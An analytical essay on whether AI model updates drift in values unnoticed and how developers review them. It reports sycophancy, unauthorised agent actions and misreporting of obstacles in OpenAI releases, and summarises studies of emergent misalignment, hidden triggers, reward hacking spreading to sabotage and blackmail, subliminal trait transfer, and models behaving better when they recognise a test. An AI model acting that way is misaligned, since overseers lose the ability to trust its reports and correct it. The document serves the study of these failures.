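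Drug researchers face a similar problem when a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard for the next trial (Beryl and Vach, 2011, *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*). If each new drug has to keep only half the effect of the one before, the third replacement may have only an eighth of the original effect. *A victim of its own progress* recommends tying the permitted loss partly to the original trials against a placebo. If every new drug had to keep half of the original effect, the total loss could never exceed half, however many replacements followed.

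A new version should be compared with the last version as well as with a fixed baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1% on self-harm in simulated conversations, well above the 81.6% scored by GPT-5.3 Instant, the first model in the table. A developer who compared only those two would have missed the 6.6-point drop since June. OpenAI has sometimes used two baselines. On mental health, it found GPT-5.1 Instant slightly worse than the October 2025 version of its predecessor but better than the August version.

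Old baselines also become less useful. The developer can't use the first version to judge how a later model should behave with tools the first version lacked. Deliberate changes accumulate, so after a few years the developer may struggle to say which differences from the original were intended. And if the tests can't detect a particular shift, comparing the model with an older baseline won't reveal it.

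### Limits on total change, and repairs

A developer could also limit the total change, for instance by refusing any version that scores more than three points below the original. The hospital's chatbot would exceed that limit at the fourth update, and the developer would have to repair it before continuing. This prevents a large loss on anything the developer measures, but an average can hide a large change in a few conversations. A model that behaves as before in 99% of conversations and does the opposite in the other 1% has changed by only one point.

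Developers can also limit change during training by penalizing a model for moving away from a reference copy. Bhatia and colleagues found that a heavier penalty reduced the change in a model's opinions. But if the developer uses the latest version as the reference for each update, the penalty applies only to changes since that version. Keeping the original as the reference avoids this, though it also holds back improvements.

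The best reason to doubt that losses will keep accumulating is that developers repair faults. In October 2025, an update to GPT-5 raised its score on emotional reliance from 50.7% to 97.6% and its score on mental health from 27.3% to 92.6%, on tests that OpenAI described as new. The May 2026 update raised GPT-5.5 Instant's score on gore from 60.4% to 79.7%. With corrections this large, a lineage need not decline at all, and the scores in the August table are roughly what you would expect from a developer that introduces some faults and repairs others.

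Developers can repair only the faults they know about, so a decline that shows up in neither tests nor complaints can continue. Good scores over many updates are therefore weaker evidence about untested dispositions than about tested ones.

Repairs may also fail to remove a shift. Liu and colleagues trained 11 copies of a model with political leanings ranging from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, then tried to make each neutral. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data worked for all of them. DPO on balanced data left them close to where they started, and a strongly partisan model needed data that leaned clearly the other way to become neutral. With some training sequences that included reinforcement learning, no mixture of data made the most partisan models neutral.

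A successfully corrected model can be less stable than one that never needed correction. Liu and colleagues took models that leaned Democratic after three stages of training and trained them further on Republican answers. Models that had leaned Democratic since the first stage switched 28% of their Democratic answers, while those that had started with a Republican lean switched 83%. After only two stages of training, the gap was much smaller, 26% against 37%. Both kinds of model could score the same against any baseline, yet the next update might move one much further than the other.

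## What review updated models receive

The parity argument holds only if developers test updates as thoroughly as first releases. They have some reason not to, because an update looks less risky than a new product and updates come more often. Company policies and laws set a minimum level of review, and the published record shows roughly what developers have done beyond it.

### What triggers a new evaluation

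Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of rules for dangerous capabilities, required a comprehensive assessment of a model if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning had accumulated. Claude Opus 4.1, a minor release of August 2025, met neither condition, but Anthropic tested it anyway and published the results in an addendum to an earlier system card. The version of the policy that took effect in February 2026 relies instead on regular reports about the risk from Anthropic's models taken together, with a further analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable one.

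OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The April 2025 version applies to incremental updates that turn out to be much more capable than expected. Its thresholds are also based on ability. According to OpenAI's August 2026 card, one way for a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity is to "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help. (A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to the software's makers.) OpenAI's rules then call for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). A model could become much less scrupulous without crossing any of these thresholds if it gained no new skills.

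California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The developer decides what counts as substantial and only has to explain in its safety framework how it decides. The biggest companies must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. That risk depends partly on a model's values, but an update that made a chatbot more flattering or a little less honest would rarely pose a catastrophic risk.

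The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to covering values. Signatories agree to update their report on a model when its capabilities or propensities change materially, for example through further training. These propensities include a tendency to act against people's intentions. The Code also allows lighter treatment of models that resemble one already assessed. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, argues by analogy that a developer need not start again after an update that neither adds capabilities nor weakens safety features.

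A change in a model's values is harder to use as a trigger for evaluation than a change in its capabilities. A developer can estimate whether a model has become more capable from the computing power spent on it or from a few quick benchmarks, but there is no comparable shortcut for values. To find out whether a model's propensities have changed materially, the developer usually has to run the same evaluation that the change was supposed to trigger. A rule requiring some tests of values after every round of training would avoid this problem, but many of those tests would find nothing.

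### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of review concerns GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update, fully rolled out on 25 April 2025, that made the model sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of honesty or their interests. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. CNN reported one exchange in which a user said they had stopped taking their medication and begun a spiritual awakening, and the model replied that it was proud of them. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

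OpenAI made its model more flattering unintentionally. It tests many small changes to its training separately, then combines them into one candidate model. The changes in this update were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, and one added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

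A small calculation shows how changes that are harmless one at a time can do this. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs give the honest reply 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If the thumbs have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the honest reply leads by

0.4(1 − w) − 0.5w = 0.4 − 0.9w.

The numbers in this example are invented because OpenAI hasn't published the real ones. A change that raises w from 0 to 0.25 leaves the honest reply ahead by 0.175, and so does a second change of the same size when OpenAI tests it alone. With both changes, w is 0.5 and the flattering reply is ahead by 0.05, so training favours flattery. Testing each change separately therefore can't replace testing the combined candidate, which OpenAI also tested.

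OpenAI ran automated tests of the candidate's mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users seeking direct help to do harm, though OpenAI also tested how its models answered questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Finally, a small number of users tried the model in an A/B test, in which some people get the new version and others the old one. OpenAI reserves red-teaming and tests of severe risks, such as bioweapons, for models that may be at the frontier. It also does some red-teaming of risky new products. The candidate fell into neither category because it changed the personality of a year-old model.

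The automated results generally looked good, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while and the company had research under way on mirroring and emotional reliance. OpenAI had to weigh the good results against a few testers' misgivings, and it chose to release the model, which it later described as "the wrong call".

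OpenAI should have given the A/B test less weight. The company judges such tests partly by the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings each version receives, and it had just trained this model to earn thumbs-up. A model that had learned to please people would do well on that measure whether or not it had become more helpful. The testers were the only independent check on sycophancy, and only their doubts correctly suggested a problem.

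OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The company knew that the model might fall short of this standard and could have written a test for it, as it promised to do afterwards.

Having separate versions did help with the repair. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

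OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a release, give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. It wrote that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch" and said it would explain the known limitations of incremental updates too.

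### What OpenAI retested in August 2026

The August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of OpenAI's review more than a year later. OpenAI had tuned the model for ChatGPT, to make it more reliable with facts and its answers more focused. The 28-page August card, which also covers the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, has no section on alignment, although the July card had reported that the earlier Sol took more severe unrequested actions than its predecessor. OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra covers alignment on pages 20 to 43, including work by the UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluation company Apollo Research. About 28 more pages cover how well monitors can follow what the model is doing.

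OpenAI may have run tests that it left out of the card. It also had a reasonable basis for omitting some alignment tests, because the July versions stayed in use for coding and other work tasks, while the August versions were for chat. A test of whether a model deletes the wrong virtual machine matters less for a model that has no virtual machines to manage. But sycophancy is mainly a problem in chat models, and the August card contains no score for it, fifteen months after OpenAI promised to make such tests part of its release process.

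In other areas OpenAI repeated much of its testing. It ran all four of its tests of laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, set the models hacking challenges, and had them attack simulated computer networks. It added new tests of how the models treat teenagers. It also compared the July and August versions of Sol on whether they refuse dangerous requests. On severe biology requests, the share of safe replies rose from 94.3% to 95.4%. On cybersecurity requests, it rose from 98.1% to 99.9% for prompts from real use but fell from 99.8% to 98.2% for synthetic prompts. The comparison was at least a partial check on the model's dispositions, in an area where OpenAI had decided beforehand what the right answer was.

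OpenAI explains its omissions, some more convincingly than others. Its strongest explanation is for skipping a biology test in which the model predicts how well altered virus shells will package their contents. This is one of three tests for OpenAI's higher biological threshold, and a model has to pass the mark on at least two of them. August's Sol had already fallen far short on the other two, scoring 5.27% against a mark of 30% and 12.55% against a mark of 90%. A perfect score on the third test could not have changed the decision, though skipping it left OpenAI with less information about the model.

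OpenAI also skipped its tests of self-improvement, on the grounds that the August Sol performed much like the July one on several general tests of intelligence. This argument from similarity is weaker, because a model can improve at one task while its general scores stay the same. It is still fairly persuasive for a small update, since AI research probably depends on many of the skills those tests measure.

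The cybersecurity results come from near-final checkpoints. OpenAI reports that it added no training designed to advance hacking ability between those checkpoints and the released models, and treated the results as representative. Strictly, a result applies only to the weights tested, but large new hacking skills seem unlikely to appear in the last stretch of training for a chat model. A more serious gap is that the card contains no result for VulnLMP, the only test it lists for the Critical level in cybersecurity. VulnLMP tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in widely used software. OpenAI concluded that the models were below Critical because their measured abilities were similar to those of the July versions, which were also below Critical.

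If a developer did not train a model for hacking, that is some reason to think the model has not become better at it, but this kind of argument is much weaker as a reason to skip tests of values. OpenAI did not train GPT-4o for flattery, yet the April 2025 update made it more flattering. Similar scores on intelligence tests don't justify skipping those tests either, since a model can become more deferential or more reckless without becoming more intelligent.

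OpenAI measured safety at the models' lowest reasoning setting, because most people use them that way, and measured dangerous abilities at the highest. Both choices are sensible, but the same release gave Plus and Pro users a slider for how much effort the model puts into a reply, and the card has no separate safety scores for the higher settings.

### A lower self-harm score and the decision to release

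OpenAI's tests found a fault in the August Sol, which scored 6.6 points lower than the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant in simulated conversations about self-harm. On the standard self-harm test, which grades only the last reply in a conversation, the scores were almost the same, 93.4% and 93.7%. The fault seems to have appeared mainly in long exchanges with a persistent user.

OpenAI released the model because its trial with real users had shown no increase in bad replies. That evidence is arguably better than results from simulated users, who are adversarial by design, but its strength depends on the trial's size, which OpenAI does not give. If the old model gave a bad reply in one conversation out of 10,000, OpenAI would need about 78,500 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a threefold rise. ChatGPT has enough traffic to collect that many easily, so the trial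 may well have been large enough. A small trial, though, would probably have found no increase even if the rate had tripled.

OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-4o in April 2025, when it also trusted a trial with users over a warning from elsewhere. The later trial was better because it measured the fault in question rather than whether people liked the model. But after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had committed to blocking releases based on imperfect measurements "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". That commitment does not require blocking every model that loses a few points on a hard test, and the August Sol still scored better than the May version of GPT-5.5 Instant. Still, OpenAI let a favourable trial with users outweigh a statistically significant decline on a matter of life and death.

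### What 143 changelogs show

The most frequently cited figures on updates in general come from The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. Its researchers examined 143 changelogs, the notes in which companies list changes to their products, from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI between October 2023 and January 2025. Their summary, *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, classifies 61.1% of updates as potentially increasing systemic risk and 4.8% as concentrating on safety and security. (Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number out of 143, so the researchers were probably counting something slightly different from changelogs.)

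Many of these updates did not involve retraining. The examples include web search in Mistral's chatbot, longer outputs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the launch of Google's Gemini app on iPhones. An iPhone app can increase risk by bringing a model to more people, but it does not change the weights. The 61.1% is therefore not the share of updates that might have changed a model's values, which the summary does not give.

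The researchers also write that updates "mostly avoid oversight and comprehensive assessments". Changelogs are poor evidence for this, because companies use them to tell customers what is new and have little reason to list the tests they ran. The claim may well be true, but the study better supports the claim that updates are frequent and can be substantial. On average, updated models did 10.2% better on graduate-level questions and 32.3% better on mathematical reasoning than at their first release. A customer who relied on an evaluation of the first version could therefore have been using a noticeably different model from the one evaluated.

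### Addenda in the autumn of 2026

By late 2026, OpenAI was publishing safety documents for quite small updates. Its *Deployment safety* page listed eight recent cards and addenda, the earliest for an update of 7 October. This improved on its earlier practice. In October 2025, the company updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) appeared 24 days after the update. OpenAI may have had the results beforehand, but nobody outside the company could read them until then.

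The card for the 7 October update, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has the alignment section that the August card lacked. It covers tests of whether the models obey restrictions, heed warnings and avoid deceiving users, for example when a search tool is broken. Three weeks later, on 29 October, OpenAI changed GPT-6 Luna again to make its replies shorter and less flattering, and published an addendum the same day. Infobae gives these scores from it, each out of 100:

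| Test | 7 October | 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

All five scores fell. The new version also made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures, although fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna made in August. Shorter replies don't fully explain the drop in the health scores, because OpenAI adjusts the main HealthBench score for length. The drop on MentalHealthBench is about 2.2 standard errors if the old score was as uncertain as the new one, so it is probably more than noise.

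The update, which was meant to make the model flatter people less, therefore seems to have made it less accurate, and OpenAI measured and published that decline. But according to Infobae, the specialist site Mixed pointed out that OpenAI's note on the update included no sample conversations or comparative results for flattery, so readers could not check how much less the model flattered people.

A review published as an "addendum" can also cover a powerful model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that operates desktop software and that OpenAI places at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Its alignment tests include a honeypot, a tempting opportunity to cheat planted by the testers. IT之家's *OpenAI 公示 GPT-6.1 Terra 安全测试* reports that in a simulation of 48,690 tasks, the monitor flagged Terra 22 times for actions of severity 3 or above,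 64% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol. But in a test where several AI agents worked on code together, Terra took unauthorised actions in 11 of 80 samples, or 13.75%, compared with 1.25% for GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI, which had released Terra to all its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users, stressed that simulated results may not match real use.

The same pattern appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), which includes the self-improvement tests that OpenAI had skipped in August. thezvi quotes its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI also found that they had become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests, and it responded by adjusting what they refuse. The review therefore led to a change in the models, although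 on thezvi's reading the change only partly solved the problem.

Reviews of major releases also contain errors. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected health scores in the card for its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, because it had misconfigured the tests. By the autumn, OpenAI's review of updates appears to be lighter than its flagship review mainly because it is less deep and uses outside evaluators less. There is less evidence about other developers. Anthropic tested at least one minor release, Claude Opus 4.1, more than its policy required, while Cursor's five-hour cycle leaves time for much less testing.

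### When lighter review is reasonable

Lighter review of an update can be sensible. The chance that a harmful shift gets through is the chance that a model contains one multiplied by the chance that the tests miss it. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of a harmful shift and full review misses a fifth of them, so the chance that one gets through is 2%. If a small update has only a 2% chance of a harmful shift and a quick review misses half, the chance is 1%. The quick review misses a larger share of harmful shifts, but the update still carries less risk than the new model, and the developer can use the time saved to review models that need it more.

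Delaying an update can also do harm. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update reduced bad responses to people in distress by 65–80%. If it had held the update for another month of general testing, people in distress would have been talking to the worse model for that month. A developer that treats every update like a new flagship model may fix faults more slowly.

This reasoning depends on knowing in advance which updates are unlikely to shift a model's values. The Future Society's researchers propose full assessments for updates that add capabilities, features or platforms, and simplified assessments or none for minor performance improvements. They use the GPT-4o update to show why their proposal matters, but a developer applying their categories could easily have classed that update as minor, since it added no platform or striking new ability and OpenAI expected it to be subtle. The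 categories sort updates by what the developer intends to change, so they can miss value drift, which is by definition unintended.

The amount of training is not a reliable guide either, since most of the shift in Bhatia and colleagues' small model came early in fine-tuning. A better rule would base the review on how the developer trained the model. An update that adds a reward based on users' approval should get a thorough test for flattery even if it is otherwise minor, because it is easy to guess that such a reward might make the model flatter users.

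The risks from small updates also add up. If a model gets twelve updates a year, each with a 1% chance of a harmful shift, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one harmful shift that year is about 11%. That is several times the 2% risk that the developer accepted for one major release.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Review sometimes stops an update. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

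This is the strongest evidence for the retraining argument in the record so far. The fault was in the model's tendencies rather than its capabilities. OpenAI found it in a finished candidate and kept that candidate from the public, consistent with premise 3, that a developer can do this. It did so even though it had a lot to lose by holding back a flagship model. It published the card for GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later, so the delay was short, but users never got the version that failed.

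It is only one case, and it came after a summer in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, so OpenAI had an especially strong reason not to release a model that exceeded its authority. The comparison with GPT-6.1 Terra is also puzzling, because OpenAI released Terra even though it took unauthorised actions in more than one in eight samples of one test. There may be a good explanation, such as a difference in how severe the actions were or in the two models' overall test results. Without GPT-6.1 Astra's test results and OpenAI's pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether both models faced the same standard.

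### Failures of practice and failures of principle

More testing by the developer would have prevented some of these failures. The GPT-4o update is the clearest example. OpenAI would probably have found the change if it had given the old and new versions a few hundred conversations in which users described bad plans or false beliefs. It could have written those conversations, because it already had a written standard and suspected a problem. The failure reflects badly on OpenAI's review in 2025 but is little evidence against the claim that a developer can check an update.

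More testing would not have changed the decisions on the August Sol's self-harm score or Terra's unauthorised actions, because OpenAI already had the results. As with the July Sol's severe actions, OpenAI had not set a limit beforehand, at least publicly. This too is a problem of practice that a developer could fix without advances in the science of evaluation.

A failure of principle would be a harmful change in values that passed every behavioural test the developer could reasonably have run. None of the updates described here is a clear example, but this is only weak evidence that such failures are rare, because an update is publicly recorded as a failure only if somebody notices the change. People noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because it was blatant and hundreds of millions of people were talking to the model. If another update had changed the model's behaviour only in rare circumstances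 that neither testers nor users had yet encountered, its system card would look like that of a sound update.

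## Value changes that behavioural tests can miss

The public record can't show how often an update changes a model's values without anyone noticing. Experiments can provide better evidence, because researchers who alter a model on purpose know what they did and can check whether ordinary tests detect the change.

An update causes a latent shift, relative to a set of test inputs, if it changes the model's values but not its results on those inputs, apart from chance variation. A shift that is latent for one set of tests may be obvious in another.

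### Why more tests only sometimes help

Tests can miss a shift by chance. Suppose an update makes the hospital's chatbot hide its uncertainty when staff ask about drugs in pregnancy, and one question in 5,000 is on that topic. If the developer draws 1,000 test questions at random from real use, there is an 82% chance that none of them is about drugs in pregnancy. With 15,000 questions, the chance falls to 5%. Developers can catch an unsampled shift like this by testing more, although they may need to test a great deal more.

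A conditional shift appears only when the input contains a cue that is absent from the tests. The missing guardrails in Santos-Grueiro's grid were such a cue, and more tests of the same kind could not have revealed it. If the hospital's chatbot misbehaves only when a question arrives inside a patient's electronic record, the developer must likewise guess that the format matters or take questions from a source that includes such records. (The boundary with unsampled shifts is blurred. A cue that turns up once in a million real conversations is just a rare situation to a company that can replay 20 million.)

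The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. More tests won't expose a change in its values if it detects those too, so the developer needs more realistic tests or evidence from real use.

### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour far outside that task. Betley and colleagues reported this effect, which they named emergent misalignment, in 2025 and in *Nature* in January 2026. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. It sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or lied about facts.

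*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts resembled a coding task. In one variant, the model gave misaligned answers only when the prompt contained a trigger. Betley and colleagues also trained two comparison models, one on the same requests answered with secure code, and the other on the same insecure code but with users requesting it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither seemed to become broadly misaligned, which suggests that the misalignment came from what the insecure code implied about the assistant who wrote it.

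Any developer would notice a model that gives misaligned answers to a fifth of ordinary questions. The original result is therefore better evidence that narrow training can shift values broadly than evidence that tests will miss the shift.

Whether tests miss it depends on how many kinds of conduct they cover. Many later studies reused eight of Betley and colleagues' questions and reported a single rate. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared this with a much broader test. They trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets, which gave 104 altered models, and put 3,202 test items to them about eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out items on the subject of the training itself. If r is the rate of some misconduct before training and r′ the rate after it, their measure of the shift is

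(r′ − r) / (1 − r),

so a rise from 50% to 65% counts as 0.3, because the model has used up 30% of its room to get worse.

The eight models scored an average of 0.00 on the eight usual questions after training on insecure code, and the same after training on one set of wrong mathematics. The broader test showed a shift of 0.18 in discrimination after the insecure code and 0.31 in deception after the mathematics. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers barely changed. The usual questions didn't cover these kinds of conduct, and asking about more kinds was enough to find the shifts.

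The eight questions tracked the overall size of the change quite well but were poor at showing what had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misconduct. A developer comparing two versions by such a score could easily conclude that nothing had changed when one had become more deceptive.

The two most recent models in the study shifted least, which supports the defender of retraining. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 0.001 and Gemma-4-31B 0.079, against 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. But Gemma shifted by 0.425 in deception despite its low average, and Domingues and colleagues suspect that their training method reached too little of Qwen's unusual architecture to have much effect. They also trained each combination only once, and Ministral lost some general ability, which may account for part of its score.

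### Cues left over from training

Dubiński and colleagues looked for conditional shifts in models that seemed to have escaped emergent misalignment. In one experiment they trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and did as well as the original GPT-4o on a truthfulness test. But when the researchers moved the same questions to a maritime setting, 4.3% of its answers to a question about making money quickly were misaligned, as were 8.7% of its answers to one about boredom on a trip.

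The effect was larger with insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues mixed it with ordinary helpful conversations, as might happen if a few bad examples slipped into a developer's training data. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When it had a standing instruction to format its answers like code, the figure was 22.3%. Asking more standard questions would not have revealed this, because none of them contained this formatting cue.

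Betley and colleagues tested for misalignment but missed one of these shifts, in models that wrote insecure code for users with a legitimate purpose. Dubiński and colleagues retested the models with questions presented as material for a class. The GPT-4.1 version gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with only 0.3% for the GPT-4o version.

Further training removed most of such a shift in one experiment. Dubiński and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been fine-tuned only on insecure code and trained it on 10,000 examples of good conduct. Misaligned answers almost vanished on the standard questions and fell to 0.41% with the coding cue, or about ten answers in 2,400. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, so the repair was not quite complete.

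The cues that trigger unwanted behaviour can be hard to guess. Some developers try to stop models learning unwanted lessons with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable or expected, so that the model doesn't generalise from it. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, this mostly suppressed an unwanted persona under normal conditions. The persona came back when a test included the same instruction, and often when it included a different instruction that shared only a few words with the original or meant the opposite. Dubiński and colleagues think someone who doesn't know which training data were bad is unlikely to find the right cue.

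### Cheating on coding tasks

Reward hacking, unlike deliberately putting poisonous recipes into an update, happens in ordinary training, as it did with Composer and GPT-5.1. In a November 2025 Anthropic study, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks from the company's own production training, then trained it on those tasks by reinforcement learning. The model learned to cheat. It also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety research, although the training had rewarded none of these other behaviours.

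Anthropic then gave the model safety training on prompts that resembled ordinary chat. Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained in agentic tests, where the model carries out tasks with tools. A developer who ran only the chat-like tests would have concluded that the training had removed the misalignment.

This shift was conditional, but a competent developer would think of the condition, as Anthropic did. A model that behaves well in chat can still behave badly with tools, so a developer who gives a chat model more tools should not rely on the chat results.

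MacDiarmid and colleagues also found three remedies for the wider misalignment. Preventing the cheating worked, as did more varied safety training. Inoculation prompting reduced the misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude.

Other researchers have had mixed success in reproducing the effect. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce it with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. In a discussion of the work, Golechha and colleagues agreed that rates of misalignment were low on all but one test and that the error bars were fairly wide. Another attempt, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found reward hacking but no egregious misalignment.

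Jose and Stastny (2026) replicated the effect more clearly in *Shallow Beliefs*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which it could pass by cheating but not by solving the problem. Versions that learned to cheat became more misaligned across ten measures, including whether they would blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system. Versions trained on problems without the loopholes did not. The effect can therefore occur without Anthropic's models or data, but weaker results elsewhere suggest that it depends on details nobody yet understands.

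Jose and Stastny also tested whether a model's present behaviour predicts what its next round of training will do. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained some copies on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. These copies seemed to accept this. They spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of their own attempts to cheat. Learning to cheat then did more damage to them than to the other copies, though it should have done less because they no longer treated cheating as bad. On a scale from 0 to 1, the four runs with the extra documents had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five ordinary cheating runs.

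These models came from an attempt to make a model safer, unlike the fragile ones that Bakman and colleagues built on purpose. The documents had already raised the model's score on the blackmail test, which gave some warning, and a developer who repeated the tests after the reinforcement learning would have seen the misalignment clearly.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train one model on another's output, and they can first filter out anything objectionable. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025, and in *Nature* in 2026, that filtering may not be enough. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait, then trained a "student" model on the numbers. The student named the teacher's favourite animal as its own more often than it had before training. Misalignment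 passed from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and extended it to preferences for people. They trained each student on 10,000 sets of numbers and compared it with a control student whose teacher had no preference. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, the control named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers, and a student whose teacher favoured him did so in about 78%. Inspecting the data would not have helped much, because a simple statistical classifier scored only 0.53 at telling a panda-loving teacher's numbers from a neutral teacher's, where 0.5 is guesswork.

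The effect was weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers, and one model, Ministral-8B, showed almost none of it. Some students became less likely to name the teacher's favourite. Among Qwen's students, the share of proper one-word answers about animals fell from about 99% to about 50%, so a developer who compared the old and new versions on almost any question about animals would have noticed something wrong.

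The most serious limit comes from Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA trains a small add-on to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning peaked at certain add-on sizes and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Cursor trains all of Composer's weights, so this result suggests Composer may not be at much risk. But Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in GPT-4.1 when they used OpenAI's training service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose what method that service uses.

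Nief and colleagues also found that the trait depended on context, which makes it a conditional shift. In one setting, a student named the wolf in 8.9% of answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers when its standing instructions matched those used in training, but in only 12.9% when it had no instructions. A tester who left out the instructions would have seen a slight change at most.

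*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up traits related to the teacher's, so a tester who knows the teacher's trait and tests for it can still miss the effect. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that paraphrasing the data failed to stop traits from passing to the student in many cases, though a modified training method suppressed them while keeping much of what the student was supposed to learn.

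A developer may train an updated model on its predecessor's output. The two models share a starting point, much as the teacher and student in van der Weijden and colleagues' experiments started from the same weights. If the predecessor had a slight unwanted tendency, filtering examples of it out of the output might not keep it out of the next version. But most of the detailed evidence concerns simple preferences, such as a favourite animal, which are much simpler traits than a disposition to deceive.

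### When a model recognises the test

A model that reasons before it answers sometimes writes that it may be in a test. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run, though OpenAI was training the model for other purposes.

A change in how often a model recognises tests can distort a comparison between versions. Suppose both versions would misbehave in 1% of real tasks but always behave well when they recognise a test. If the old version recognises 3% of tests and the new one 50%, the developer will measure misbehaviour rates of 0.97% and 0.5%, and may wrongly report that the update roughly halved misbehaviour.

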